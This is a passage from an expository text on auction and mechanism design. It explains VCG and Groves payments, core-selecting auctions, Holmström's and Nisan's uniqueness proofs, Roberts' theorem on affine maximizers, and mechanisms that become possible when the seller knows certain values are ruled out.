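Ausubel and Milgrom compare VCG revenue with the *core*, the set of outcomes in which no group of participants could all do better by trading among themselves. The result of the apple sale is not in the core, because C could offer the seller 5.50 for both apples, which would leave C and the seller better off than under VCG.

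In any core outcome, A and B must pay at least 6 between them. A pays at most 5 and B at most 2, so A must pay at least 4 and B at least 1. VCG charges both of them these minimums, so the payments total 5, which is less than the 6 the core requires.

Ausubel and Milgrom prove that, in general, a bidder's VCG gain is the most that bidder could get in any core outcome. If all the bidders can get their largest core gains in the same outcome, as buyers 1 and 2 can with the houses, VCG revenue equals the lowest revenue in the core. Otherwise, it is lower than that.

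This cannot happen if the items are *substitutes* for every bidder, which means that a higher price for one item never makes a bidder want less of another. The apples are not substitutes for C, who wants both at 2.50 each but neither if the price of one rises to 4 and the other stays at 2.50. Houses are substitutes for a buyer who wants only one, and identical items are substitutes for a buyer whose marginal values fall, as with the vans.

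To see why the condition works, let $w(S)$ be the greatest total value when only the bidders in $S$ take part, and let $N$ be the set of all bidders. Under VCG, bidder $i$ gains $w(N)-w(N\setminus i)$, the amount by which their presence raises the total. Suppose that a bidder never adds more to a larger group than to a smaller one. If the members of some group $G$ joined the remaining bidders one at a time, each would then add at least as much as they add to the full group. Hence

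$$\sum_{i\in G}\big[w(N)-w(N\setminus i)\big]\;\le\;w(N)-w(N\setminus G).$$

The gains of $G$ are on the left, so the seller and the remaining bidders keep at least $w(N\setminus G)$, the most they could create without $G$, and have no reason to trade on their own.

When items are substitutes, a bidder adds less value to a larger group of bidders. A new bidder takes some items from the others, which affects them like a rise in the prices of those items. Because the items are substitutes, the others then value the remaining items more highly, so the next new bidder has to take something more valuable from them and adds less.

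The opposite happens with the apples. If only C is there, the total is 6, and adding A alone doesn't raise it. But if B has already joined, adding A raises the total to 7. Under VCG, A and B each receive the full gain of 1, although together they add only 1.

In the license example, the problem disappears if National values each license at \$1 billion instead of wanting the pair or nothing. With the original values of \$2 billion for Metro and Coast, each of them displaces \$1 billion of National's value, so the government receives \$2 billion.

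Ausubel and Milgrom prove that, when all bidders regard the items as substitutes, an extra bidder never lowers revenue, losers can't gain by colluding, and nobody gains by bidding under several names. They also prove a converse. Suppose bidders may have any values under which a package is worth the sum of its items. If even one bidder might also have values that violate the substitutes condition, then the other bidders' values could be such that all of these problems occur. Ausubel and Milgrom don't show how often that would happen, but the main reason to allow package bids is that some bidders value items more together than separately, which violates the condition.

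They claim that a higher bid never lowers revenue when the items are substitutes, but their theorem covers only added bidders. *Revenue Non-monotonicity in Matching Markets* (2026) shows that a higher bid can reduce VCG revenue from \$1 to zero even with substitutes. Suppose two buyers each value house X at \$1 and have no use for house Y. One gets X and pays \$1. If the losing buyer now values Y at \$1 as well, each can have a house without displacing the other, so both houses are free. This seems less troubling than the sale of the licenses, because no losing bidder has offered the seller anything better.

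### Giving up some truthfulness for revenue

Some sellers respond by choosing payments in the core. For the apples, such a *core-selecting auction* might split the shortfall of 1 equally between the winners, so that A pays 4.50 and B pays 1.50. The seller then receives 6, and C has no better offer to make.

The drawback is that A's bid now affects A's price. If A bids 4.10 instead of 5, A and B still win, but the VCG payments become 4 and 1.90, which leaves only 0.10 to split. A pays 4.05 and saves 0.45. But if B makes a similar cut, C wins both apples. Designers therefore usually choose the core prices that give bidders the least reason to misreport, according to *Weakest Bidder Types and New Core-Selecting Combinatorial Auctions* (2025). The paper lists Australia, Canada, Switzerland and the United Kingdom among the countries that have sold spectrum this way. In a US spectrum auction where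 the Federal Communications Commission used a VCG rule, some winners paid nothing for packages even though the losers had bid competitively. The paper cites a suggestion that a core-selecting rule could have prevented some of these zero prices.

Ausubel and Milgrom (2002), in *Ascending Auctions with Package Bidding*, propose an auction with rising package bids that ends in the core for the reported values. When the items are substitutes, honest reporting is a Nash equilibrium and gives the same result as VCG, so the results differ only where VCG might fail. However, even with substitutes, honest reporting is only an equilibrium in their auction, while it is a dominant strategy under VCG.

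### Stating and computing the values

Rothkopf's first objections concern the work required before anyone pays. With $n$ different items, a bidder may need to value all $2^n-1$ possible packages, which is 1,023 for ten items and more than a million for twenty. The auctioneer must then find the best allocation among all the bids, and solve the problem again with each winner left out in turn to calculate the payments. No known method does this quickly in every case.

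Bidding truthfully can stop being the best strategy if the auctioneer settles for a good allocation instead of the best one. Suppose A bids 4 for one apple, B bids 1 for one, and C bids 6 for both. To save time, the auctioneer accepts the highest bid per apple first, then the next highest that fits. A wins first because C bids only 3 per apple. C's bid no longer fits, so B wins the other apple. The winning bids total 5, although C would have brought 6. Without A, the same method gives C both apples. Under the VCG formula, A therefore pays $6-1=5$ for an apple worth 4, and would have done better to bid less than 3 and lose.

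The amount of communication and computation required depends heavily on what buyers want. A buyer who wants only one of ten houses can state ten values instead of 1,023, and Roughgarden notes that a computer can then find the best assignment and the VCG payments quickly, even for many buyers. Ausubel and Milgrom doubt that complexity is the main reason VCG is rare, since Chile has used other kinds of package auction for school milk programs and London has used them for bus routes.

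Bidders may not have to report all their values either, because an auctioneer can raise prices in steps and ask only what each bidder would buy at those prices. *Iterative Vickrey Auctions via Linear Programming* (2025) explains that the auctioneer can calculate VCG payments from prices that clear the market with everyone present and would still clear it if any one bidder left. For the painting with values of 10, 8 and 5, a price of 8 meets both conditions. The collector buys at 8 without revealing that she would have paid 10, and if she left, the bidder who values the painting at 8 would be willing to take it.

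How much this saves varies, and for the two apples with the original bids it saves nothing, even if the auctioneer can set a different price for each bidder. A, B and C would each win in some of these markets and lose in others, so each must be indifferent between winning and losing. Their prices therefore have to equal their full values of 5, 2 and 6.

*On the Communication Requirements of Verifying the VCG Outcome* (Lahaie and Parkes, 2008) measures how many numbers are needed to prove to an outsider that an allocation and its payments are correct. When each buyer wants one item, verifying the VCG payments as well takes no more numbers than verifying the efficient allocation alone. When several identical units are for sale and buyers' marginal values fall, one price is enough to verify the allocation, but verifying the VCG payments can take as many numbers as there are units.

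### When honest bids are costly

Bidders who expect to lose may not bother to bid. Rothkopf gives an example with one item and two bidders, one with a value equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10 and the other with a value equally likely to be anywhere from 5 to 10. If the second bidder is honest, the first can't win with a value below 5, so any cost of bidding makes it better to stay out. The seller earns 4.58 on average if the first bidder always bids, but only 3.33 if that bidder stays out when its value is below 5. A minimum price of 5 would protect the seller, but the seller would have to know the range of the second bidder's values to set it. Rothkopf concedes that ordinary ascending auctions have the same problem.

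Budgets cause a different problem. In an example from Ausubel and Milgrom, a company values each of two licenses at \$1 billion but can't bid more than \$1.2 billion for any package. One rival bids \$800 million for a license. A second rival will bid either \$1.1 billion for a license or nothing. If the company could bid its true values, VCG would charge it \$800 million in either case, which is within its budget.

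Even with its bids limited, the company still has no dominant strategy, because its best bid for a single license depends on whether the second rival takes part. If the rival stays out, the company should win both licenses, but its bid of \$1.2 billion for the pair wins only if it bids less than \$400 million for one. If the rival takes part, the company should win one license, and it must bid more than \$800 million to do so. Sellers can't easily tell when a bidder faces such a limit. Rothkopf advised a bidder who valued a license at \$85 million but could finance only \$65 million, and the seller could not have detected that gap from the bidding.

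In New Zealand's second-price spectrum auctions, one firm bid NZ\$100,000 and paid NZ\$6, and another bid NZ\$7 million and paid NZ\$5,000. Ausubel thought such gaps between bid and price would embarrass a government. Encryption could hide the winning bid, at least in a simple second-price auction, but Rothkopf knew of no practical method for VCG in general. For identical items, the clinching auction is another remedy.

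Collusion between a winner and a loser is easier to sustain under VCG than when winners pay their own bids. Suppose two bidders value an item at \$100 and \$90, and the first bribes the second to let the item go for \$10. In a second-price auction the first still bids \$100, so the second can't profit by breaking the deal. If winners pay their own bids, the first has to bid \$10 to get the low price, and the second can take the item by bidding \$11.

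Rothkopf also objects that a series of auctions may not be truthful even if each auction is, as with the prints sold one after another. Juda and Parkes have proposed selling options to deal with this.

Rothkopf declines to rank his thirteen reasons, because their importance depends on the sale. He writes that a huge gap between bid and price could cause a government auction to fail, but might hardly matter to a company buying supplies from many competing firms. He also acknowledges that bidding software might avoid some of the problems.

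In 2007 he knew of no commercial use of VCG beyond simple second-price auctions and sales of identical items at a market-clearing price. Facebook and Google have since used it to sell advertising. This was comparatively easy because an advertiser usually wants one slot and bids a single number per click, and software can repeat the sale millions of times. Using VCG to sell spectrum licenses to companies that need particular combinations is still hard.

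## Why efficiency and truthfulness force Groves payments

Under fairly mild conditions on the values participants might have, any efficient and truthful rule must charge Groves payments. A seller who dislikes VCG's low revenue therefore can't switch to payments of another kind without giving up efficiency or truthfulness. In the sales so far, the second-price auction for the painting, the highest losing bid for the prints and the multi-unit Vickrey rule for the vans are all efficient and truthful, and they all charge Groves payments. GSP, the uniform price for the vans and the core-selecting payments for the apples charge something else, and each gives somebody a reason to misreport.

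### One item and a rival bid of 5

Suppose a single item is for sale, a bidder's only rival has bid 5, and the auction is efficient and truthful.

The price a bidder pays for winning can't depend on how much she bids. If winning with a bid of 9 cost more than winning with a bid of 7, a bidder with a value of 9 would bid 7. So there is one price for winning and, by the same reasoning, one price for losing, which need not be zero.

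Efficiency requires the bidder to win if her value is above 5 and lose if it is below 5. Suppose winning cost 6 more than losing. A bidder with a value of 5.50 would win by bidding honestly, but she would be 0.50 better off losing, so she would bid less than 5. If winning cost only 4 more than losing, a bidder with a value of 4.50 would lose by bidding honestly, but she would be 0.50 better off winning, so she would bid more than 5. Any difference other than 5 would give some bidder a reason to bid dishonestly, so winning must cost exactly 5 more than losing.

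The argument doesn't determine what she pays if she loses. The seller could pay her 1 whether she wins or loses, or charge her an entry fee of 2, and the amount could depend on the rival's bid. Payments of this form are the Groves payments for this sale. The rival gets an item worth 5 to him when she loses and nothing when she wins, so her two payments differ by 5. Both include the same term, which she can't change.

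Nisan proves a version of this for any choice in which each participant either wins or loses. If losers pay nothing, the mechanism is truthful exactly when raising a winning bid never makes it lose and each winner pays the *critical value*, the bid above which that participant wins. Efficiency matters only because it sets the critical value at 5. If the seller favored her and let her win with any bid above 4, the truthful price would be 4.

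### Prices for outcomes

When there are more than two outcomes, the first step is still to establish that the participant's report affects their price only by changing the outcome. Nisan shows that a mechanism is truthful exactly when two conditions hold for any fixed reports by the others. First, the participant's price for each outcome is the same for every report that leads to that outcome. Second, the mechanism chooses the outcome that is best for the participant at those prices, among all the outcomes their report could bring about.

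Let $V(a)$ be the others' total reported value at outcome $a$. Any payment by a participant who reports $v$ can be written as

$$p(v)=r(v)-V(a),$$

where $a$ is the outcome that follows from the report and $r(v)$ is a remainder. So far this is only bookkeeping, since $r(v)$ is defined as the payment plus $V(a)$. The payment is a Groves payment if the remainder is the same for every report $v$, so the task is to show that it can't vary.

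Whether it can vary depends on the participant's *domain*, the set of value functions the designer considers possible for them. In 1977 Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont proved that only Groves payments are possible when the domain is unrestricted, meaning that the participant might attach any values to the outcomes.

To prove that case, suppose the remainder is 3 higher at outcome $a$ than at outcome $b$. Since any values are possible, the participant's values could make everyone's total 1 higher at $a$ than at $b$ and far lower at every other outcome. The efficient choice is then $a$. With a payment of the form above, the participant's gain is everyone's total minus the remainder. A false report that leads to $b$ would reduce the total by 1 and the remainder by 3, so the participant would be 2 better off lying.

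The proof uses values that would be strange in most auctions. For example, it might require a van company to want exactly two vans, and only if company C gets the third. A seller who knows that bidders care only about their own vans can rule out such values, and then the proof no longer works.

Restricting the domain can also make the conclusion false, because a payment rule has fewer misreports to deter when fewer values are possible. Laffont and Maskin (1980), in *A Differential Approach to Dominant Strategy Mechanisms*, report that a referee found examples in which an efficient, truthful mechanism outside the Groves family existed on one domain but not on a larger domain containing it. The theorem therefore needs a new proof for restricted domains.

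*The uniqueness of dynamic Groves mechanisms on restricted domains* (Yoon, 2020) traces how these proofs developed. Green and Laffont also covered a domain of continuous value functions. In 1978 Mark Walker proved the theorem for concave value functions on a convex set of outcomes. His result applies, for example, to a town choosing the size of a park, if each extra hectare is worth no more to a resident than the one before. In 1979 Bengt Holmström proved the theorem for all *smoothly connected* domains, a class that includes the earlier cases.

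### Finding the payment by integration

Laffont and Maskin's method is less general than Holmström's, but it produces the payment directly. They assume that a single number describes each participant's values and that everything changes smoothly with it.

Suppose three residents' favorite sizes for a park are 3, 6 and 9 hectares. A resident whose favorite size is $\theta$ values a park of $K$ hectares at $\theta K-K^2/2$, which is greatest at $K=\theta$. The efficient size is the average of the three favorites, 6 hectares.

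If a resident raises their reported favorite by a small amount, the park grows by a third of that amount. When the report is honest, an extra hectare is worth $\theta-K$ to the resident. The payment therefore has to rise at the rate

$$\frac{dp}{d\theta}=\frac{\theta-K}{3},$$

because at any other rate the resident would gain by exaggerating or understating slightly. If the other two residents' favorites sum to $S$, then $K=(\theta+S)/3$, and integrating gives

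$$p=\frac{\theta^2-S\theta}{9}+h(S).$$

This is a Groves payment. Laffont and Maskin point out that its free term is a constant of integration. This term can depend on the others' two reports in any way, not just on their sum.

The pivot payment is the member of this family equal to $(K-S/2)^2$, the square of the difference between the park's chosen size and the size the others would have chosen without the resident. The resident who wants 9 hectares raises the size from 4.5 to 6 and pays 2.25. The one who wants 3 lowers it from 7.5 to 6 and also pays 2.25. The one who wants 6 doesn't change it and pays nothing.

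### Holmström's proof

Holmström's theorem requires only a smooth path between any two value functions in the domain, so a participant's values don't have to be described by a single number. The path consists of value functions $v_t$, where $t$ runs from 0 to 1. Every $v_t$ must be in the domain, and the value of each outcome must change smoothly with $t$. For the outcomes that the mechanism chooses along the path, the rate of change must also stay below some limit $L$.

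A convex domain always has such paths, because it contains every mixture $(1-t)v_0+tv_1$ of any two of its members. Along each path, an outcome's value changes at the constant rate $v_1(a)-v_0(a)$. As $t$ rises, the efficient choice moves to outcomes with higher rates, so the chosen outcome's rate always lies between its values at the two ends of the path.

Fix the others' reports, and let $a_t$ be the outcome and $r(t)$ the remainder when the participant reports $v_t$. Let

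$$T(s,t)=v_s(a_t)+V(a_t)$$

be everyone's total if the participant's true values are $v_s$ but the report is $v_t$. The participant's gain is then $T(s,t)-r(t)$. Since the mechanism is truthful, a participant with values $v_s$ can't gain by reporting $v_t$, so

$$r(s)-r(t)\;\le\;T(s,s)-T(s,t).$$

The right-hand side is the total value lost if the mechanism chooses $a_t$ when the values are $v_s$. Because the mechanism is efficient, this loss is never negative, and it is zero when $s=t$. So if we hold $t$ fixed and vary $s$, the loss is lowest at $s=t$. A smooth curve is flat at its lowest point, so when $s$ is close to $t$, the loss is tiny even compared with the distance between $s$ and $t$. The remainder can't rise by more than this loss as $s$ moves away from $t$ in either direction, so its slope at $t$ must be zero.

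Two things could still go wrong. The loss might have a kink at $t$, or the remainder might jump. The limit $L$ deals with both. The best total changes at a rate of at most $L$, and so does the total at any fixed $a_t$. The loss is therefore at most $2L|s-t|$, and applying the same inequality with $s$ and $t$ exchanged gives

$$|r(s)-r(t)|\;\le\;2L|s-t|.$$

This rules out jumps and means that the remainder has a slope at almost every point, and that integrating those slopes gives its total change. The same is true of the best total, so its kinks are too rare to affect the integral. The slope of the remainder is zero almost everywhere, so the remainder is the same at both ends of the path. Since a path joins any two value functions in the domain, the remainder can't depend on the participant's report.

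In the sale with a rival bid of 5, the path can run from a value of 0 to 10. The best total stays at 5 until the bidder's value reaches 5 and then rises with it, so there is one kink. At that point the item passes from the rival to her, the others' total falls by 5, and her payment rises by 5, so the remainder doesn't change.

### When there are finitely many outcomes

With a finite number of outcomes, it is enough for the domain to be *connected* (roughly, in one piece), and the path doesn't have to be smooth.

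In Nisan's proof, two outcomes are close if, for every $\varepsilon > 0$, two possible value functions lead to those outcomes and differ by at most $\varepsilon$ at every outcome. A participant with either value function must not gain by reporting the other. These conditions fix the difference between the two prices to within $2\varepsilon$. Since $\varepsilon$ can be as small as we like, only one difference is possible. Brown University's *Uniqueness of the VCG Mechanism* (2020) gives an example in which a bidder loses with a value of $10-\varepsilon$ and wins with a value of 10. Winning must cost between $10-\varepsilon$ and 10 more than losing for every such $\varepsilon$, so the difference is 10.

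A chain of close outcomes then fixes the price difference between any two outcomes it joins. If no chain connected some outcomes to the rest, the value functions corresponding to the two groups would lie a positive distance apart, leaving a gap in the domain. This last step requires finitely many outcomes, because the smallest of finitely many positive distances is positive, while infinitely many can shrink towards zero.

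Nisan shows that on a connected domain, any truthful choice rule, efficient or not, determines each participant's payment except for a term that the participant's own report can't change. Groves payments make the efficient choice rule truthful. Any other payments that do so can differ from them only by such a term, so they are Groves payments too.

A connected domain isn't always enough to force Groves payments when there are infinitely many outcomes. Suppose a town can put a fountain anywhere along a road one kilometer long, and only one resident cares where it goes. Her house could be anywhere on the road, and she loses 1 for each kilometer between her house and the fountain. The efficient choice is to put the fountain at her door. Since nobody else cares, under a Groves payment she would pay the same amount wherever she said she lived.

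The town could instead charge her 0.50 for each kilometer between the fountain and the western end of the road. If she claimed to live 100 meters farther west, she would save 0.05 but lose 0.10 from having the fountain in the wrong place. She therefore reports honestly, even though the charge isn't a Groves payment. Holmström's proof doesn't apply because her value for a spot, as a function of where her house is, has a kink when the house is exactly at that spot, and any path through her domain crosses such kinks.

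If the fountain could go in only eleven spots, 100 meters apart, the same charge would no longer give every resident a reason to report her location truthfully. A resident who lived just east of the midpoint between two spots would hardly care which of them the town chose, so she would claim to live farther west to save 0.05.

### Which sales the theorem covers

All the sales in the earlier sections have a finite number of outcomes, so efficiency and truthfulness force Groves payments if each buyer's possible values form a connected set. The value of a print or a click can be any number in an interval, which is connected. For the vans, any weighted average of two lists of falling marginal values is another such list, so the set of possible lists is convex and therefore connected. The set of possible package values is also convex if the seller rules out only negative values.

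The value functions for which the items are substitutes don't form a convex set, because the items may not be substitutes under the average of two such functions. But multiplying a value function by a positive number doesn't change whether the items are substitutes, so we can connect any two of these functions by shrinking one to zero and then growing the other from zero.

The designer's knowledge about one participant can also depend on the others' reports. *Revenue-Optimal Efficient Mechanism Design with General Type Spaces* (Prasad, Balcan and Sandholm, 2025) gives the example of an auctioneer who doesn't know an item's quality and knows only that the bids will either all be close to some high value or all be close to some low one. The set of possible bids is in two pieces, but once the others have bid, the auctioneer knows which piece contains the last bidder's value. The theorem still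 holds because it fixes the others' reports from the start.

Yoon extends the theorem to decisions that repeat while participants' information changes. A participant's value is then the expected sum of their present and future values, with later values counting for less, and much of the argument for a single decision carries over. Truthfulness is a little weaker here, since honesty is best for a participant only if the others are honest too.

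### Why only the pivot payment is left

The theorem leaves the free term open, so a seller who doesn't want the money from the painting can choose a term that returns most of it. Under the Bailey-Cavallo rule, which Mackenzie and Trudeau describe, each of the $n$ bidders receives $1/n$ of the second-highest bid among the others. With bids of 10, 8 and 5, the collector still pays 8, but she and the second bidder each receive a third of 5, and the third bidder receives a third of 8. The refunds total 6, so the seller keeps 2. A bidder's own bid doesn't affect their refund, so the rule is truthful.

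For the park, we can choose the free terms so that the residents' payments sum to zero whatever they report. With the current reports, the residents who want 3 and 9 hectares would each pay 1.50, and the one who wants 6 would receive 3. Laffont and Maskin credit Groves and Loeb with showing that this is possible for such values when there are at least three participants, and prove that it is impossible with two under fairly general conditions. It is also impossible to return all the money in every case when selling a fixed number of identical items. *Undominated Groves Mechanisms* (2012), which compares mechanisms that never run a deficit, relies on Holmström's theorem to exclude mechanisms outside the Groves family.

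Three conditions reduce the family to VCG.

1. Each participant might value every outcome at zero.
2. Nobody who reports honestly ends up worse off by taking part.
3. The mechanism never pays anyone.

To see why, suppose that participant $i$ does value everything at zero and says so. The mechanism then chooses whatever is best for the others. Let $M$ be the others' total at that outcome, which is also the best total they could have without $i$. The participant's Groves payment is $h_i-M$. It can't be positive, because then $i$ would lose by taking part, and it can't be negative, because then the mechanism would pay $i$. Therefore

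$$h_i=M.$$

This is the free term of the pivot payment. Since $h_i$ doesn't depend on $i$'s report, it has the same value whatever $i$ reports, so $i$ always makes the pivot payment.

The second condition alone gives $h_i\le M$, so no efficient, truthful mechanism that participants join willingly can charge any of them more than the pivot payment. In the example where Metro and Coast paid nothing for their spectrum licenses, no other auction with these properties could have earned the government anything. The core-selecting rule for the apples charged A 4.50, which is 0.50 more than the pivot payment, so it cannot be truthful.

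Two deficits from the first section are also unavoidable. The town collected 60 in pivot payments for a library that cost 90. It can't collect more without giving up efficiency or truthfulness, or making some resident worse off, as Clarke's equal shares did. In the trade between a seller who values an item at 4 and a buyer who values it at 10, the buyer pays at most 4. If the seller might have valued the item at more than 10, the seller must receive at least 10, so someone has to cover a deficit of at least 6.

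The seller can sometimes charge more if a value of zero is impossible. Suppose everyone knows that the collector values the painting at 9 or more, and the highest rival bid is 8. She always wins, so the seller can charge her 9 instead of 8 without making her lie or stay away. Prasad and colleagues describe the general version, Krishna and Perry's *weakest-type mechanism*. It replaces $M$ with the lowest total, including the participant's own value, that her possible values allow. If the domain is connected, the resulting payment is the highest compatible with efficiency, truthfulness and willing participation.

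Other conditions can single out the pivot payment. Mackenzie and Trudeau require that no bidder prefer another bidder's result to their own, and that neither the bidders nor the seller lose by taking part. For a fixed number of identical items with one to a buyer, VCG is the only efficient and truthful mechanism that meets these conditions, even if the seller is allowed to pay bidders. The Bailey-Cavallo rule violates the first condition because the second bidder for the painting receives 1.67 and would rather have the third bidder's 2.67. More mechanisms qualify if the seller can produce extra items at rising cost.

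The result for the prints doesn't require quasilinear utility either. Kurashita and Sakai (2025), in *Egalitarian-equivalent and strategy-proof mechanisms in homogeneous multi-object allocation problems*, cite several proofs that efficiency, truthfulness and a few mild conditions lead to the highest-losing-bid rule even when wealth affects what buyers will pay. They then ask whether such a rule can meet a further fairness standard, under which everyone is exactly as well off as they would be with some common bundle.

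With Ada, Ben and Cleo, the highest-losing-bid rule meets this standard. The common bundle is a print at a price of 5. Ada and Ben get that bundle, and Cleo, who values a print at 5, is indifferent between it and nothing. If a fourth buyer values a print at 3, the rule fails the standard, because he would rather have nothing than a print at 5. No other rule can meet the standard while satisfying efficiency, truthfulness, willing participation and a ban on paying buyers, because those conditions determine the payments.

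### Testing GSP and the uniform price

We can test whether a rule that picks the efficient allocation based on the bids is truthful by adding a bidder's payment to the others' total value and checking whether the sum ever changes with the bidder's own bid. The next table shows this sum for the airline under GSP when the hotel bids \$4 a click and the surf school bids \$2.

| Airline's bid | Airline's slot | Airline pays | Others' total | Sum |
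|---|---|---|---|---|
| \$1 | None | \$0 | \$1,000 | \$1,000 |
| \$3 | Lower | \$200 | \$800 | \$1,000 |
| \$10 | Top | \$800 | \$400 | \$1,200 |

The sum is \$200 too high in the last row, so GSP isn't truthful, even though honest bids were an equilibrium in this example. If a click were worth only \$5 to the airline, it would gain \$200 an hour in the top slot by bidding honestly, but \$300 in the lower slot by bidding \$3. Bidding \$3 is also more profitable than bidding honestly for any other value between \$4 and \$6.

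An even quicker test shows that the print auction isn't truthful. Ada pays 8 if she bids 10 and 5 if she bids 6, but in both cases she and Ben each get a print. A truthful mechanism can't charge her different prices for the same outcome when only her own bid changes.

The uniform price for the vans fails in a similar way. In the next table, company A bids only for the vans it wins, while B and C bid honestly.

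| Vans A wins | A pays | Others' total | Sum | A's VCG payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 14 | 18 | 4 |
| 2 | 12 | 8 | 20 | 10 |
| 3 | 24 | 0 | 24 | 18 |

If each buyer wanted one van, only the first two rows would arise, and the uniform price would pass. It fails when A buys a second van, because A pays 2 too much.

The theorem also rules out payment formulas that nobody has tested. If a search company ranks advertisers efficiently by bid and charges losers nothing, VCG prices are the only truthful ones, so the company cannot replace them with a truthful price that is easier to explain.

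Changing the form of the auction doesn't avoid Groves payments. Suppose the winner of the painting pays half the second-highest bid. Each bidder's best strategy is to bid twice their value, so the bids are 20, 16 and 10, and the winner pays 8 as before. In general, a designer can turn any auction with dominant strategies into a truthful mechanism by asking for values and playing the strategies on the bidders' behalf. This is the *revelation principle*. The payments stay the same, so the theorem applies to the original auction too.

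Nisan shows that the theorem also holds if each bidder's strategy is best whatever values the others have, as long as the others follow their own strategies. That explains why the clinching auction for the vans ended with VCG payments, and why GSP run with a rising clock gives VCG prices. In both auctions the result is efficient, losers pay nothing, and bidders don't need to know their rivals' values. In an ordinary GSP auction, the equilibrium bids depend on what advertisers know about each other, so the theorem doesn't determine the payments.

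### What is truthful without efficiency

A seller may be willing to give up efficiency to help a favored group or raise more money. In 1979 Kevin Roberts described everything that remains possible when participants might have any values at all. Suppose there are at least three outcomes, each of which some set of reports would bring about. Then every truthful mechanism is an *affine maximizer*, which chooses the outcome $a$ with the greatest

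$$c_a+\sum_i w_i\hat v_i(a).$$

The number $w_i$ is a weight for participant $i$, and $c_a$ is a bonus for outcome $a$. Both are fixed in advance. Lavi, Mu'Alem and Nisan, in *Two simplified proofs for Roberts' theorem*, call these mechanisms "weighted VCG". A participant with a positive weight pays

$$p_i=h_i(\hat v_{-i})-\sum_{j\ne i}\frac{w_j}{w_i}\hat v_j(a)-\frac{c_a}{w_i},$$

which is a Groves payment if all the weights are equal and there are no bonuses.

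Suppose the bidder who values the painting at 8 is a museum, and the seller gives it a weight of 2. Its bid counts as 16, so it beats the collector's 10. The museum pays 5, because any bid above 5 would have won. The seller can also set a minimum price by adding a bonus to the option of keeping the painting. If the weights are equal and the bonus is 9, the collector wins with her bid of 10 and pays 9, but if the highest bid were 8, the seller would keep the painting. In both cases, the painting may not go to the bidder who values it most.

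If one participant has all the weight and there are no bonuses, that participant decides alone, as in the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem. Payments allow compromises between participants, but Roberts's theorem limits those compromises to weighted sums.

*Truthful Implementation and Preference Aggregation in Restricted Domains* (Carbajal, McLennan and Tourky, 2012) corrects a flaw in the usual statement of the theorem. Suppose a mechanism always chooses the first participant's favorite outcome and breaks ties in favor of the one the second participant likes least. This is an affine maximizer that gives the second participant zero weight, yet that participant has a reason to lie. The correct version requires a truthful rule for settling any ties left to participants with zero weight. The paper also extends the theorem to infinitely many outcomes with continuous values, which covers decisions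 such as the size of a park.

With only two outcomes, many other rules are truthful. The town could build its library if at least two of the three residents value it at more than 30, and charge everyone 30 if it builds. This is majority voting, and no resident can gain by misreporting. But the decision doesn't depend on any weighted sum of the values. The town would build the library for values of 31, 31 and 0, but not for values of 29, 29 and 1,000.

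Auctions also allow more truthful rules than Roberts's theorem suggests, because bidders usually care only about what they get. Suppose a hall has room for Ada's event, worth 10 to her, or for two smaller ones, worth 8 to Ben and 5 to Cleo. An efficient mechanism would choose Ben and Cleo. Nisan points out that when a single number describes each participant's value, a mechanism can instead choose the outcome with the greatest sum of squared values. Ada then wins, since $10^2=100$ is more than $8^2+5^2=89$. Her critical value is $\sqrt{89}$, or about 9.43, and charging her that amount makes the rule truthful.

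For richer values, Nisan gives a condition that every truthful choice rule has to meet. If a change in one participant's report moves the choice from $b$ to $a$, the participant's reported value for $a$ must not have fallen relative to the value for $b$. On convex domains with finitely many outcomes, any rule that meets this condition has payments that make it truthful.

When buyers want several identical items, their values are more restricted than in the general case but cannot be described by a single number. Dobzinski and Nisan (2010) note in *Multi-Unit Auctions* that full efficiency still requires Groves payments in this setting. But they also construct truthful auctions that are not affine maximizers and always achieve almost the maximum total value. Giving up even a little efficiency can therefore make new kinds of truthful auction possible.

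They were looking for auctions that a computer can run quickly when there are very many items, but their result is mostly negative. Among auctions whose allocation doesn't depend on the currency in which bidders state their values, no truthful auction that runs quickly can guarantee more than half of the greatest possible total value. A fast method can come as close to that total as the seller likes if bidders are honest, and VCG reaches it exactly if computing time doesn't matter.

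## When other payments are possible

The theorem that an efficient mechanism must use Groves payments depends on several conditions, any of which can fail in practice. A seller may know that some values are impossible, or participants' values may have kinks. A town may accept a rule that rewards honesty only on average. One buyer's information may affect another's value, and a buyer may lack the money to pay their full value for an item. Some of these failures give the designer more choice, while others stop VCG from working.

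### Gaps between possible values

Suppose a seller knows that a buyer values an item at either 2 or 8, and a rival has bid 5. Efficiency requires the buyer to win with a value of 8 and lose with a value of 2. If the buyer pays nothing after losing, the seller can charge any price from 2 to 8 for winning. At a price of 3, a buyer who values the item at 8 gains 5 by being honest, and one who values it at 2 would lose 1 by exaggerating. The only Groves price is 5. The earlier argument for that price relied on buyers with values just above and just below 5, but this buyer cannot have such values.

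The seller can vary the price only within the gap between the rival's bid and the lowest value at which the buyer wins. If values come in steps of 1,000 and ties go to a rival who bids 5,000, the lowest winning value is 6,000, so the price can be anywhere from 5,000 to 6,000. Unlike in VCG, the seller has to be right about the gap. For example, if the price is 8 and the buyer values the item at 6, she will decline it, and it will go to the rival, who values it less.

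In an example from Prasad and colleagues, two items, A and B, are for sale, and the gap is between wanting A and wanting B. The seller knows that a bidder wants exactly one of them and values it at 4 or more, but doesn't know which one she wants. Her rivals bid 3 for B and 1 for A. She reports that she wants A and values it at 5, so she gets A and the rival who wants B gets B.

The rivals would have a total value of 4 without her and have 3 with her, so VCG charges her 1. The weakest-type mechanism replaces the 4 with 5, the lowest total that her possible values allow. That total occurs if she wants B and values it at 4, because she then displaces the bid of 3. She pays $5-3=2$. But the seller could charge her 4 for whichever item she wants.

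| Rule | Price if she wants A | Price if she wants B |
|---|---|---|
| VCG | 1 | 3 |
| Weakest-type mechanism | 2 | 4 |
| Flat price | 4 | 4 |

The flat price is truthful because the item she wants is worth at least 4 to her and the other is worth nothing. It is also efficient, since she should win whichever item she wants. But it isn't a Groves payment, which would have to be 2 higher for B than for A because taking B displaces a bid of 3 and taking A displaces a bid of 1. That difference matters only for a bidder who might want either item, and the seller has ruled such bidders out.

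If the seller knows less, the price has to fall. Suppose the bidder might value A at 4 and B at 5. The efficient allocation still gives her A, for a total value of 7, compared with 6 if she gets B. At a flat price of 4, she would claim to want only B. To prevent this, A must cost at least 1 less than B, so she pays 3 for A.

Prasad and colleagues turn this reasoning into a general rule. The payment for outcome $a$ is $h_a$ minus the others' total value, as in a Groves payment, but the free term $h_a$ may now differ between outcomes. It has to satisfy two kinds of limit:

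$$h_a\le \ell_a,\qquad h_a-h_b\le d_{ab}.$$

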